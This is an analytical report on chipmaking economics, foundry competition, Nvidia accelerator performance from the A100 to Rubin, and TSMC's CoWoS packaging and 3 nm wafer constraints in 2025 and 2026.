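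Still, fixed costs can't fully explain the consolidation. The cost difference between one full fab and three is only about $4,300 a wafer, so a market for 150,000 wafers a month should have room for three companies of equal size. Fixed costs also don't explain why Intel fell behind at 10 nm after years of outspending TSMC on factories and research. ICLE sees Intel's fall as evidence that every node gives a company that is behind a new chance to overtake the leader. That is true for the three remaining companies, but no new company has joined them.

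### Whether N2 "should not exist"

In 2024 Jon called N2 an economic "monstrosity" that should not exist without the concentrated spending of about five customers. He then clarified that he meant the next node in general more than N2 itself. Each node costs more than the last, and at some point the remaining customers won't be able to pay for another.

Patel agreed that this had been about to happen. Apple had long been the customer that paid for new nodes, but when 3 nm chips arrived, it put them in only about half of its new iPhones and kept the rest on 5 nm for a fourth year. He added that Samsung was paying for new nodes with its earnings from memory, and Intel with what remained of its old monopoly in PC processors, rather than with foundry profits. Patel replied to Jon that AI had created enormous demand for the newest chips just as the phone business was running out of money for them.

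AI makes such a difference because its chips sell for enough to absorb the customer's design costs. Yeung and colleagues say that designing a 5 nm chip cost more than $540 million in 2020. Patel's firm, SemiAnalysis, thinks such estimates are far too high. Its *The dark side of the semiconductor* says that start-ups it worked with had brought out 7 nm chips for $50 million to $75 million, software included. Suppose a new node makes each chip worth $20 more to its seller. The seller would need to sell 27 million chips to recover a design cost of $540 million, or 2.5 to 3.75 million at the start-ups' figures. Apple can sell either number, but even the lower one is a lot for most companies. An AI accelerator sells for about $30,000, so spreading $540 million over a million of them would add $540 to the cost of each, less than 2 percent of the price.

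SemiAnalysis also says the cost of a transistor kept falling at 5 nm and 3 nm, but only for customers that buy wafers in large volume. So Jon was right that new nodes depend on a few huge buyers. Patel correctly predicted who the new buyers would be, although phone makers still usually buy a new node's early wafers.

### Liang Mong-song and the knowledge that moved with him

Jon's comparison of chipmaking to an apprenticeship suggests that engineers learn much of it from other engineers. If so, a company that is behind should be able to catch up by hiring the right people. Liang Mong-song's moves from TSMC to Samsung and later to SMIC are two tests of this idea.

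Liang joined TSMC in 1992 and, in Jon's account, rose to second or third in its research organisation, with nearly 300 patents. He then lost a contest for the top research job and left in 2009. He later went to Samsung, and a number of TSMC engineers followed him. Jon says Liang told Samsung to skip gradual improvement and go straight to the leading edge. Samsung had a 14 nm FinFET phone chip on sale in early 2015, ahead of TSMC's equivalent, and won back a large part of Apple's business.

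Morris Chang responded by putting TSMC's researchers on a night shift. Jon credits it with finishing TSMC's FinFET process, but most accounts connect it with the 10 nm process that came next. TSMC also sued Liang over trade secrets, and in 2015 Taiwan's Supreme Court barred him from working for Samsung until the end of that year. By 2016 TSMC was making all of Apple's new iPhone processors. Liang became co-chief executive of SMIC in 2017, and SMIC began producing 14 nm chips two years later.

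Samsung and SMIC both made unusually fast progress after hiring Liang, which is good evidence that knowledge moves with people. But he didn't start from nothing at either company. Samsung already had modern fabs, thousands of engineers and the profits from memory. SMIC bought its machines from the same foreign suppliers as everyone else, and Khan and Flynn calculate that state subsidies came to more than 40 percent of its revenue between 2014 and 2018, compared with about 1 to 3 percent at TSMC, Samsung and Intel.

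SMIC had also been hiring from Taiwan long before it hired Liang. Its founder, Richard Chang, had sold a Taiwanese chip company to TSMC, stayed for less than a year and left for Shanghai with a large group of Taiwanese engineers. Khan and Flynn estimate that SMIC took perhaps a thousand engineers from Taiwan's chip industry, yet they describe its 14 nm process as five years behind the leaders. Engineers who know how their old employer solved its problems can save their new employer years of failed experiments, but it still has to solve the problems of the next node itself.

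Hiring from TSMC has become less useful since then, because the company divides its knowledge into smaller parts. Jon said Taiwanese chip companies used to be much more open internally and became compartmentalised after Liang's move and SMIC's rise. A competitor now has to hire whole teams to get what a few senior people might once have brought.

In its annual reports, TSMC has put the share of its staff with doctorates at around 4 percent, or some 3,000 people, and the share with master's degrees at about half. Patel's claim that of TSMC's 75,000 workers, "like 50,000 have a PhD or something insane" can't be right. Taiwan's universities award fewer than 4,000 doctorates a year in all subjects, so 50,000 would be more than twelve years' worth. He was closer when he said that a job at a company that makes chip machinery requires at least a master's.

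### Specialised suppliers and Patel's 70-25-5 rule

Equipment accounts for as much as 80 percent of the cost of building a fab, according to Khan and Flynn. A newcomer can buy this equipment rather than invent it, provided that export rules allow the sale, so specialisation has made chipmaking easier to enter in one respect. But a fab uses more than 50 types of machine and hundreds of materials, and often only a few companies can supply each one. EUV lithography, for example, needs ASML's machines and a special photoresist, and Japanese firms dominate the photoresist market, according to Defense One (2024). Converting other factories doesn't help much either. A fab built for analogue or power chips can't make advanced logic, according to the OECD.

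Patel's rule of thumb is that every layer of the industry has one to three competitors, and that in the most competitive layers they split the market about 70, 25 and 5 percent. In contract chipmaking, TSMC's 2025 revenue was about $122 billion, or 67 or 68 percent of the $181 billion Yole Group estimates for all foundries. Figures for other layers come from the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2025), Epoch AI, Yeung and colleagues, and MacroPolo's *AI Chips Key Takeaways*, and some are several years old.

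| Layer | Largest share | Others | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | TSMC, 90% | Mainly Samsung and Intel | 2024 | Stanford Emerging Technology Review |
| Contract chipmaking | TSMC, about 68% | GlobalFoundries, about 4% | 2025 | Calculated from company revenue and Yole Group |
| Computing capacity of AI chips | Nvidia, over 66% | Google second by chips shipped | End of 2025 | Epoch AI |
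| Lithography machines | ASML, about 75% | Nikon and Canon | Undated | MacroPolo |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, 75% together | Smaller firms | 2021 | Yeung and colleagues |
| Licensed circuit designs | Arm, 40% | Synopsys 20%, Cadence 6% | 2020 | Yeung and colleagues |

In the layers that matter most for AI, the leader commonly has about 70 percent of the market, but the runner-up's share doesn't fit the rule of 25 percent well. No foundry besides TSMC comes near 25 percent of contract chipmaking. In design software, the two largest firms are Synopsys, with 2025 revenue of $7.1 billion, and Cadence, with $5.3 billion, according to Siegel's *Chokepoints, Tollbooths, and the Complexity of the Sovereign Semiconductor Industry*. A 70-25 split would make the leader nearly three times as large as the runner-up.

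Some layers are also much more competitive than Patel's rule allows. Examples are Arm's 40 percent and DRAM, which has three large makers of comparable size. MacroPolo describes packaging and testing as a low-margin business spread over many companies. The OECD finds that the ten largest manufacturers have only about half of the world's wafer capacity across all kinds of chips, old and new.

### The challengers in late 2026

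Intel's 18A is the most advanced process in production outside TSMC and Samsung. It has gate-all-around transistors and backside power, but its name, which suggests 1.8 nm, overstates how advanced it is. Yole Group's *Capacity, geography and the rise of advanced nodes in the semiconductor industry* likens its performance to that of TSMC's 3 nm processes, a generation behind N2. Intel uses 18A mostly for its own processors, so it pays nearly all of the process's cost. In July 2025 it warned that it might stop developing its next process, 14A, if it couldn't find a large outside customer.

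Samsung earns its money from memory chips, which makes it the challenger least likely to run out of funds. It planned a $17 billion fab in Taylor, Texas, according to Knometa (2022), and ICLE now puts the cost of the fabs there at around $37 billion. Samsung has found it harder to win customers for these fabs than to pay for them. Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract in July 2025 for AI chips from Taylor, and an October 2026 headline on the Hungarian site HardverFokusz.hu links Anthropic with a Samsung 2 nm chip. Samsung could probably add more leading-edge wafers before 2030 than any other challenger, if its yields are good enough to keep such customers.

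Rapidus, which the Japanese government and several large Japanese companies founded in 2022, has no older leading-edge process to build on. It licensed 2 nm technology from IBM and sent more than a hundred engineers to IBM's research centre in New York State to learn it. As in Liang's case, the knowledge came from another company, but this time with the owner's permission. Rapidus showed its first working 2 nm transistors in July 2025 and aims for volume production in 2027. It will then face the problem in the first row of the cost table, because it has few customers and no other chips to sell while it looks for more.

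Elon Musk's Terafab in Texas is the most ambitious plan. Tesla and SpaceX want to make, package and test logic and memory chips on one site, which would reverse much of the specialisation of the past fifty years. According to HardverFokusz.hu, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, has confirmed that Terafab will license Intel's 14A process and that Musk's team will build and run the plant. TSMC won't license its technology but may help with construction and maintenance in return for the right to rent capacity. Terafab has reportedly begun ordering machines from ASML, Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron.

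Musk is also hiring experienced chipmakers. Zafar (2026) reported in *Musk's Terafab Scores 18 Year Intel Veteran As Foundry Manager* that Gary Jiang, who spent 18 years at Intel and ran fabs in Arizona, had moved to Austin to lead the project. Jiang knows how to run a fab at scale, and Intel's licence should save Terafab years of process research. The licence also lets Intel share the cost of 14A, though it won't fill Intel's own fabs.

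The published budgets for Musk's Terafab would pay for much less capacity than he wants. Patel said in March 2026 that Musk wanted to make a million wafers a month, and that no company makes that many on any single node. At $20 billion per 50,000 wafers of monthly capacity, a million would cost $400 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape* gives the initial investment as $16.8 billion, enough for about 42,000 wafers a month if all of it were spent on logic. Alex (2026), in *Tesla and SpaceX Terafab*, gives $119 billion for the full expansion, enough for about 300,000 wafers a month.

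Terafab aims to make its first test chips in 2027, and even Intel does not yet have its 14A process in volume production. A new team would have to learn an immature process in a new building, then raise yields before adding fabs. Even if production starts in 2028, as Musk hopes, Terafab is unlikely to make a large share of the world's AI chips before 2030.

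## What made Nvidia's AI chips faster, from the A100 to Rubin

Besides buying more wafers, AI companies can get more computing from each wafer and each watt. Nvidia's chips have improved a lot on both measures. A Rubin chip can do 35,000 trillion operations a second, 112 times as many as Nvidia's best chip of 2020, the A100. TSMC's new processes account for only a small part of that increase.

| | A100 | H100 | B200 | Rubin |
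|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
| TSMC process | 7 nm | 4N (5 nm family) | 4NP (5 nm family) | 3 nm |
| Processor dies | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Transistors, billions | 54 | 80 | 208 | 336 |
| 16-bit speed, trillion FLOP/s | 312 | 989 | 2,500 | 4,000 |
| 8-bit speed | – | 1,979 | 5,000 | 17,500 |
| 4-bit speed | – | – | 10,000 | 35,000 |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 2.0 | 3.35 | 8 | 19.2 |
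| Power, watts | 400 | 700 | 1,200 | 1,800–2,300 (reported) |
| Link to other chips, terabytes per second | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Chips linked at full speed | 8 | 8 | 72 | 72 |

These are Nvidia's own "dense" figures, which assume the chip carries out every operation. Rubin's speeds come from Nvidia's product page, and the B200's are for the version in Nvidia's 72-chip rack. Rubin's power is less certain. Tom's Hardware, citing an unofficial source, reported that Nvidia had raised it from 1,800 to 2,300 watts to stay ahead of AMD.

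Rubin's memory speed has also changed. Nvidia raised its target from 13 to 22 terabytes per second, but SemiAnalysis warned that memory makers were struggling to reach it and that the first chips would probably get about 20. At the end of October, Amir (2026) reported in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* that Nvidia had quietly edited the specifications. According to PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*, memory speed fell from 22 to 19.2 terabytes per second and the speed of the link between chips from 3.6 to 3, while the FLOP/s stayed the same.

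### Breaking down the 112-fold gain

The H100 does 16-bit arithmetic 3.17 times as fast as the A100, and three changes account for the increase. It has 132 active processing blocks instead of 108, each block does twice as many operations per clock cycle, and the clock runs at 1.83 gigahertz instead of 1.41 (1.22 × 2 × 1.30 = 3.17). The H100 uses 1.75 times as much power, so it does 1.8 times as much work per watt. By TSMC's figures, the move from 7 nm to 5 nm alone would have raised work per watt about 1.4 times.

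Because the B200 stayed in the same process family as the H100, Nvidia made it faster by joining two dies in one package and raising the power by 70 percent. The 16-bit speed rose to 2.5 times the H100's, and 16-bit work per watt rose by nearly half. With Rubin, Nvidia moved to 3 nm and used most of the added circuitry for arithmetic on shorter numbers. Rubin's 16-bit speed is only 1.6 times the B200's, but its 8-bit and 4-bit speeds are 3.5 times as high.

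From the A100 to Rubin, the factors are roughly these:

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| More power per package, including the second die | 4.5–5.8 |
| Two new process generations, by TSMC's power figures | about 2 |
| 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit | 4 |
| Other changes in design | 2.4–3.1 |

A company with a fixed supply of electricity gets no benefit from the first row, so its gain over six years is 20 to 25 times.

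The split between the last two rows depends on how one measures the gain from shorter numbers. Halving the length of the numbers doubles the speed on a B200, so the table counts the two halvings from 16-bit to 4-bit as a factor of four. But on Rubin, 4-bit arithmetic is nearly nine times as fast as 16-bit, because Nvidia no longer puts much effort into 16-bit. Using that ratio, shorter numbers explain almost all of the speedup that power and manufacturing process don't.

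Faster links affect how much of a chip's rated FLOP/s a customer can use, but they don't raise the rating itself, so they are not in the table. Chips also rarely sustain their rated speed in practice because they reach their power limits first, as SemiAnalysis points out.

### Shorter numbers

In the common 16-bit format, a number has one bit for its sign, five for its exponent, which sets the rough size, and ten for its digits. A 4-bit number has one bit for the sign, two for the exponent and one for the digits. Apart from the sign, it can take only eight values: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Nvidia's format, NVFP4, makes up for this by giving every group of 16 numbers a shared 8-bit scale that multiplies all of them, so a group of tiny numbers gets a tiny scale. The scale adds half a bit per number.

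Shorter numbers save a lot of silicon because the size of a multiplier grows roughly with the square of the number of digits. A 16-bit number has 11 significant binary digits and a 4-bit number has 2, counting a leading digit that the format doesn't store, so the core of the multiplier shrinks from 121 cells to 4. Each number also needs less memory and fewer wires.

Rubin can store a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, in about three bits each. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) explains that each block of 512 weights has its own table of eight values, and the chip stores a 3-bit index into the table for every weight. The table adds an eighth of a bit per weight. Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion weights, needs about 1,490 gigabytes in a standard 4-bit format but 1,094 in this one, so its weights fit in four Rubin packages instead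 of six.

Nvidia also advertises 50,000 trillion FLOP/s for Rubin during inference, which means running a finished model. The chip must skip two of every four intermediate results to reach that speed. Nvidia's chips have been able to skip weights in the same pattern since 2020, but according to Ibarra and colleagues, nobody used the feature because it required retraining the model. Rubin's version needs no retraining, but Nvidia has published nothing on how much it reduces accuracy.

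The gain from shorter numbers will be hard to repeat, because going from 16 bits to 4 meant halving the length twice, and halving it twice more would leave a single bit.

### Why moving data costs more than arithmetic

To send a bit along a wire, a chip has to charge the wire, and a longer wire takes more charge. At 0.75 volts, each bit takes about 0.1 picojoules per millimetre (a picojoule is a trillionth of a joule), so sending a 16-bit number 20 mm across a die can take up to 36 picojoules. Mark Horowitz of Stanford estimated in 2014 that multiplying two such numbers took about one picojoule on a 45 nm chip. Multiplication takes less energy now because transistors have shrunk, but the largest dies are still as wide as they were then.

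Fetching the number from HBM takes even more energy, around 4 picojoules per bit, or 64 picojoules for 16 bits. Patel said in 2024 that the vast majority of an H100's power goes to moving data. Using each number many times once it arrives reduces the energy spent on fetching.

Patel gives the example of multiplying two matrices of 8,000 by 8,000 numbers. The result has 64 million entries, each of which takes 8,000 multiplications and about as many additions. That makes about a trillion operations, which an H100 can do in one millisecond at its rated 16-bit speed. If it fetched both numbers from memory for every multiplication, it would have to read two terabytes, which would take 600 milliseconds.

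Instead, the chip works out the result one square tile at a time. For a tile with T entries on each side, it needs T rows of the first matrix and T columns of the second, or 2TN numbers. There are (N/T)² tiles, so

numbers read = 2TN × (N/T)² = 2N³/T

Doubling the side of the tile therefore halves the reading.

| Side of tile | Read from memory | Time on an H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.5 GB | 6.1 ms |
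| 200 | 10.2 GB | 3.1 ms |
| 400 | 5.1 GB | 1.5 ms |
| 800 | 2.6 GB | 0.8 ms |

Reading the data and doing the arithmetic take equally long when a tile's side is about 590. With smaller tiles, the processor has to wait for memory. The same calculation gives about 310 for an A100 and 910 for a Rubin working with 4-bit numbers, so arithmetic speed has grown faster than memory bandwidth, even though bandwidth grew almost tenfold. But doubling a tile's side quadruples the on-chip memory it needs, and the cells of that memory have almost stopped shrinking.

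A chatbot writing for a single user can't use tiles like these. For every token (a word or part of a word), the chip multiplies each weight by a single number, then needs the next weight. An operator can get around this by serving many users at once, so that the chip uses each weight for all of them, but then each user waits longer. In Sequoia Capital's *Why Hardware-Software Co-Design Is AI’s Real 100x*, Patel gave the imaginary example of a chip that might serve 100 users at 10 tokens a second each, for a total of 1,000, or one user at 250. Any comparison of two chips at inference therefore depends on the speed each user gets.

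### Links between chips

Large models run across many chips. Patel said in 2026 that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, spread its model across 160 GPUs to serve customers. He said data moves at tens or hundreds of terabytes per second within a chip, about one terabyte per second between chips in a rack, and about a tenth of that between racks.

Slow connections between GPUs are most harmful to "mixture of experts" models, which DeepSeek and most other leading labs build. Such a model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to a few of them. The experts sit on different GPUs, so the GPUs have to exchange data at every layer that contains experts. Nvidia's fast connection, NVLink, usually joined only eight H100s, but it joins 72 B200s in the GB200 rack.

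SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* comes close to isolating the effect, because it compares Blackwell chips in groups of eight with those in the 72-chip rack, using the same model and 4-bit numbers. Between groups of eight, data travels over Ethernet at 50 gigabytes per second per GPU, an eighteenth of NVLink's speed. In the rack, the GPUs exchange data while they are still calculating, so the exchange adds hardly any time. Over Ethernet, the exchange takes longer than the calculation, so the GPUs have to wait. At 125 tokens per second for each user, the rack produced up to 4.4 times as many tokens per GPU as the groups of eight. SemiAnalysis estimates that each GPU costs $2.21 an hour in the rack, 13 percent more than the $1.95 it costs outside it.

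### Is Blackwell really 20 times faster?

In March 2026 Patel said that at 100 tokens per second, Blackwell serves DeepSeek's model and Kimi K2.5 about 20 times as fast as Hopper, the H100's generation. Blackwell's 8-bit arithmetic is only 2.5 times as fast as Hopper's.

In SemiAnalysis's published results for DeepSeek R1, the GB200 rack produced 6,310 tokens per second per GPU when each user received 54 tokens per second, 11 times the H100's 554. At 77 tokens per second for each user, it produced 5,707, 25 times the H100's 224. The ratio grew because the H100 lost 60 percent of its output at the higher speed, while the GB200 lost only 10 percent. So Patel's figure is reasonable for fast service but too high for slower service.

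Other tests of the same model give ratios from 6 to as high as 100, so a single ratio is hard to interpret without the test settings. SemiAnalysis found up to 55 for the GB200 at 75 tokens per second. For the GB300, a later Blackwell rack, it found up to 65 when both systems used 8-bit numbers and up to 100 when the Blackwell system used 4-bit numbers. Khan, in *CoreWeave Demonstrates 6X GPU Througput With NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 Vs H100*, reports a test by the cloud company CoreWeave in which the GB300 was 6 times as fast per GPU as the H100.

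Most of these results come from Patel's own company, which borrows the hardware from cloud and chip companies. But it publishes every configuration, so anyone with the machines can repeat the tests.

Software also affects performance. In July 2026 Nvidia announced that a Rubin rack at CoreWeave had produced ten times as many tokens per megawatt as Blackwell. Ibarra and colleagues had not verified CoreWeave's data, but they noticed that the Blackwell results dated from 2025, when Blackwell's software was new. Against a GB300 with software from July 2026, Rubin's lead was about twofold at up to 100 tokens per second and fourfold at around 200. Rubin's software was also still new, so its lead may grow. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes software called TileRT that made a single B200 server respond about three times as fast as a GB300 rack running ordinary software.

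### The 100-fold claim

Patel made the bolder claim in 2024 that better design could bring a 100-fold gain even if transistors stopped shrinking. Dwarkesh asked over what period, but Patel didn't give one.

He argued that most of the power goes to moving data, but eliminating data movement alone can't produce a factor of 100. If arithmetic takes a tenth of a chip's power, eliminating all data movement would gain a factor of ten. The other factor of ten would have to come from arithmetic that uses less power, and much of that saving has already come from shorter numbers. Excluding TSMC's contribution, work per watt rose by a factor of 10 to 12 from the A100 to Rubin, including the gain from the move to 4 bits.

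Epoch AI finds slower long-run trends. With the number format held constant, leading AI chips do about 40 percent more work per watt and about 30 percent more per dollar each year. At those rates, which include gains from new process nodes, a 100-fold gain in work per watt takes about 14 years, and the same gain per dollar takes nearly 18.

Patel also predicted in 2024 that each Nvidia generation would more than double performance per dollar. SemiAnalysis estimates that owning and running a GPU costs $1.40 an hour for the H100, $1.84 for the GB200 and $3.57 for Rubin. In the shortest number format each chip supports, rated FLOP/s per dollar rose by a factor of 3.8 with Blackwell and 1.8 with Rubin. In 16-bit arithmetic, Rubin delivers about a fifth fewer rated FLOP/s per dollar than Blackwell. In the CoreWeave test, Rubin produced about 1.5 times as many tokens per dollar as the GB200 at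 ordinary speeds and 3 times as many at high speeds.

The strongest evidence for 100-fold gains comes from inference. Converge Digest cites SemiAnalysis data in which the GB300 produces up to 50 times as many tokens per megawatt as Hopper, on nearly the same manufacturing process. But the largest gains occur at output speeds that Hopper can barely reach.

By 2026 Patel had changed the claim. He told Sequoia Capital that separate twofold gains in the model, the software and the chip would multiply to an eightfold gain, but that designing all three together could produce a 100-fold gain. DeepSeek, for example, chose the size of its V3 model's experts to suit Hopper, and Google's TPUs run that model badly. Patel said the cost of a given quality of AI had been falling about 60-fold a year, and that better models had contributed more than better hardware. This version is much easier to believe,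 but it now covers models and software as well as chips.

### Making AI chips in old fabs

If design matters much more than process, older fabs might be able to make good AI chips. Dwarkesh proposed this in 2026 as a way around a shortage of EUV machines, since a fab can make 7 nm chips with DUV machines alone. He said Blackwell was only three times as fast as the A100 at 16-bit arithmetic, and that part of the gain came from design improvements that engineers could apply to 7 nm chips. He guessed that 7 nm and 3 nm production were each about 150,000 wafers a month, and that a 7 nm wafer would be worth half as much as a 3 nm one. That might supply another 50 or 100 gigawatts.

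Patel did not rule it out. He said companies may accept the higher cost and power use if computing becomes valuable enough. But he thought comparing FLOP/s leaves out the main problem. An older process fits less computing on each chip, so a model has to spread over more chips, and its data crosses more of the slow links between them. Here he cited the 20-fold gap between Hopper and Blackwell.

That example supports Dwarkesh at least as much as Patel. Hopper and Blackwell are made on the same process family, so almost none of the gap came from smaller transistors. Patel said that some of Rubin's improvements would be impossible on 7 nm, but the links may not be among them. SemiAnalysis reports that Rubin's link circuits are on separate small dies, which a designer could in principle put beside 7 nm processors. Dwarkesh also suggested joining more of the old dies in one package. Patel agreed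 that this works and that Huawei does it, but said 3 nm chips can be joined the same way. Very large packages are also hard to cool and to equip with memory. Tesla's Dojo, which joined 25 dies in one wafer-sized unit, had no room for HBM.

The stronger objections are about quantity and power. Dwarkesh's threefold figure is too low: the B200 is eight times as fast as the A100 in 16-bit arithmetic, or four times per die. By TSMC's figures, logic at 3 nm is about 2.9 times as dense as at 7 nm, so a 7 nm wafer holds about a third as much logic as a 3 nm wafer, rather than half. At Patel's figure of 55,000 3 nm wafers per gigawatt of Rubins, chips from 150,000 7 nm wafers a month would match about 11 gigawatts of Rubins a year but draw about 23 gigawatts. Fabs would also have to take all of those wafers from their present customers. And the chips would need HBM, which is scarce in 2026 and supports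 more computation when paired with a Rubin.

Old fabs could add a useful amount of computing in an emergency, though far less than Dwarkesh hoped, and it would take roughly twice the electricity. Patel was right to be doubtful, although slow links are not the best reason.

### What AI tools have added to chip design

Patel called chip design the largest search problem people work on and hoped AI would help. In 2024 he said that Nvidia and Google already used AI to lay out small areas of a chip, with gains from a few percent to a little over ten percent. Nvidia had used reinforcement learning (trial and error with a score) to train a system to design adders and similar circuits. Its best adders were 25 percent smaller than equally fast ones designed by standard software, and the H100 contains nearly 13,000 circuits designed this way.

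Researchers dispute Google's results. In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues reported in *Nature* that their reinforcement learning system could arrange a chip's large blocks in under six hours, at least as well as human experts. Google used the system for its TPUs and later named it AlphaChip. In 2023 Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method and found that commercial software and an optimisation technique from the 1980s often did better. Igor Markov, another chip design researcher, argued that the original paper left out the comparisons and data needed to judge it.

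Google replied that Kahng's group had not first trained the system on earlier chips, had used much less computing power and had stopped training too soon. *Nature* investigated and in 2024 let the paper stand with an addendum. Several generations of Google's TPUs use the layouts, which is good evidence that the layouts work. It doesn't show that they beat the best commercial software, and outsiders can't check that on the TPUs because Google keeps the designs secret. Even Google reports only a modest gain, with wires 3 to 6 percent shorter than in human layouts in the blocks AlphaChip arranged.

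Language models have since begun to contribute. In 2025 Google said that AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and tests code, had removed unneeded bits from an arithmetic circuit for a coming TPU. It also made an important part of the software that trains Google's Gemini models 23 percent faster. Patel told Sequoia Capital in 2026 that models had become good enough at coding to erode part of Nvidia's software advantage. Having to write specialised code for a TPU or Amazon's Trainium used to be a strong reason for large labs to stay with Nvidia, but AI can now write much of that code.

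## How TSMC's 3 nm wafers and packaging were divided in 2025 and 2026

A Rubin needs 3 nm wafers for its processor dies and a packaging line to join those dies to memory. TSMC has been short of packaging capacity since 2023, and by 2026 it was short of 3 nm wafers too, so it had to decide which customers would get them.

### How CoWoS joins dies in one package

No die can be larger than a lithography machine's printing field of 26 by 33 mm. Even if a fab could print a die twice that size, a defect rate that leaves 40 percent of dies that fill the field working would leave only 16 percent of the double-size ones working. A company that makes two separate dies, tests them and joins only good ones gets 2.5 times as much working silicon from each wafer.

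The dies then have to exchange data almost as if they were a single die. Each of Rubin's eight memory stacks also has 2,048 data connections, and the wires in an ordinary package base are too wide to fit that many into so small a space, so TSMC puts a finely wired layer, called an interposer, between the dies and the base.

CoWoS is short for "chip on wafer on substrate", which is also the order of assembly. In the original version, TSMC etches deep, narrow holes into a blank wafer and fills them with copper. It then prints several layers of wiring on top, but no transistors. It places tested processor dies and HBM stacks face down on this wafer, where thousands of solder bumps, about 40 micrometres apart, connect them to the wiring. Resin fills the gaps and holds everything in place. TSMC then grinds down the back of the wafer to expose the copper, adds larger bumps there and cuts the wafer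 into units. Each unit goes onto a substrate, the base of the package.

The interposer's wires are coarse compared with transistors, so a machine can print neighbouring rectangles whose wires meet at the border, making an interposer larger than 26 by 33 mm. But a very large sheet of thin silicon tends to warp and crack. For Blackwell and Rubin, TSMC uses a version called CoWoS-L, in which most of the interposer is resin with copper wiring, and small silicon bridges carry the densest connections between dies.

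Packages keep growing. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said in October 2026 that the company was mass-producing packages five times the size of the printing field and developing ones of nine and fourteen times, according to 张. Simple geometry gives the number that fit on a round 300 mm wafer:

| Interposer size, in printing fields | Area | Packages per wafer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,716 mm² | about 30 | Available since 2020 |
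| 5 | 4,290 mm² | 10–12 | In production |
| 9 | 7,722 mm² | about 5 | In development |
| 14 | 12,012 mm² | 2 or 3 | In development |

At a size of fourteen fields, at least half of the wafer goes to waste at the edges. TSMC is therefore developing a method that uses large rectangular panels instead of round wafers.

### CoWoS capacity by year

TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity. When analysts asked for the 2026 figure in October 2025, managers declined to give one, according to VectorShift's summary of the call. The figures up to 2026 are rough press and analyst estimates. The 2027 figure comes from *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026), which attributes it to "market chatter".

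| End of year | CoWoS wafers a month |
|---|---|
| 2023 | about 15,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| 2025 | 70,000–80,000 |
| 2026 | 110,000–130,000 (forecast) |
| 2027 | at least 200,000 (reported; may come earlier in the year) |

If these estimates are right, capacity grew about fivefold in two years. No company could expand a leading-edge fab that fast. Chen reports that packaging machines take at least seven to nine months to arrive, which is still much less time than it takes to build a fab.

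At 10 to 12 packages per wafer, 200,000 wafers a month would yield 24 million to 29 million large accelerators a year, before rejects. If each used 2,300 watts, the higher figure reported for Rubin, 24 million of them would draw 55 gigawatts, slightly more than the 50 gigawatts Patel expects the world to add in 2027.

TSMC may not have enough 3 nm wafers to fill those packages. At Patel's 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, 55 gigawatts of Rubins would need about 250,000 wafers a month, while Dwarkesh's rough guess for TSMC's total 3 nm output was 150,000 a month. Patel's ratio seems high. A wafer holds about 60 of the largest dies, enough for 30 Rubins if every die worked, but his ratio implies only eight Rubins per wafer. Defective dies, processors and network chips would have to account for the difference. If they account for less than he assumes, each gigawatt would need fewer wafers.

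### From scarce packaging to scarce wafers

In 2023 AI companies suddenly wanted far more H100s than Nvidia could deliver. The H100's dies are made on TSMC's 5 nm family of processes, and TSMC had wafers to spare because sales of phones and PCs were weak. Packaging held up deliveries because CoWoS, the TSMC packaging technology the H100 uses, had been a niche product until then.

For the next two years, chipmakers could shift capacity from phones and PCs to data centres. Patel said in March 2026 that there was no more capacity left to shift, because Nvidia had already become the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix, the largest memory maker. He said the main bottleneck had moved from CoWoS to power and data centres, and was now moving back to chips.

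In October 2025 TSMC's managers said that wafers and packaging for AI were very tight. In January 2026 they said that the big cloud companies had planned their power supply five or six years ahead and that TSMC's wafers were now the main bottleneck, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. But in July, Wei said in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that packaging was so tight "that now it limits my customers' growth." When a Deutsche Bank analyst suggested that demand for wafers at 3 nm and below was 30 to 50 percent above supply and asked whether the real gap was larger, Wei said only that it was very big.

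The shortage is worst at 3 nm because several products moved to it at the same time. Patel says Apple took the vast majority of 3 nm wafers in 2025. Nvidia's Rubin, Google's seventh-generation TPU, and Amazon's Trainium 3 accelerator and Graviton processor followed. TSMC's list of 3 nm products, quoted in Wccftech's *TSMC Is Pouring $56 Billion Into New Fabs*, includes chips for phones and cars and the base dies at the bottom of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacks.

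TSMC had not planned for this. It normally stops adding capacity to a process once it reaches its target, but it made an exception for N3. By October 2026 it had four more N3 fabs on the way:

| N3 fab | Planned start of volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second fab | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, another new fab | First half of 2028 |
| Japan, second fab | 2028 |

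None of them could help in 2026, so TSMC had to get more wafers out of existing buildings, partly by converting 5 nm machines to 3 nm work. This seems to have worked better than one might expect. The 3 nm share of wafer revenue rose from 30 percent in the second quarter to 33 percent in the third, while total revenue rose from $40.2 billion to $46.7 billion, so 3 nm sales grew by more than a quarter in three months. Sales of 5 nm wafers stayed about level. Price increases may explain part of the 3 nm gain.

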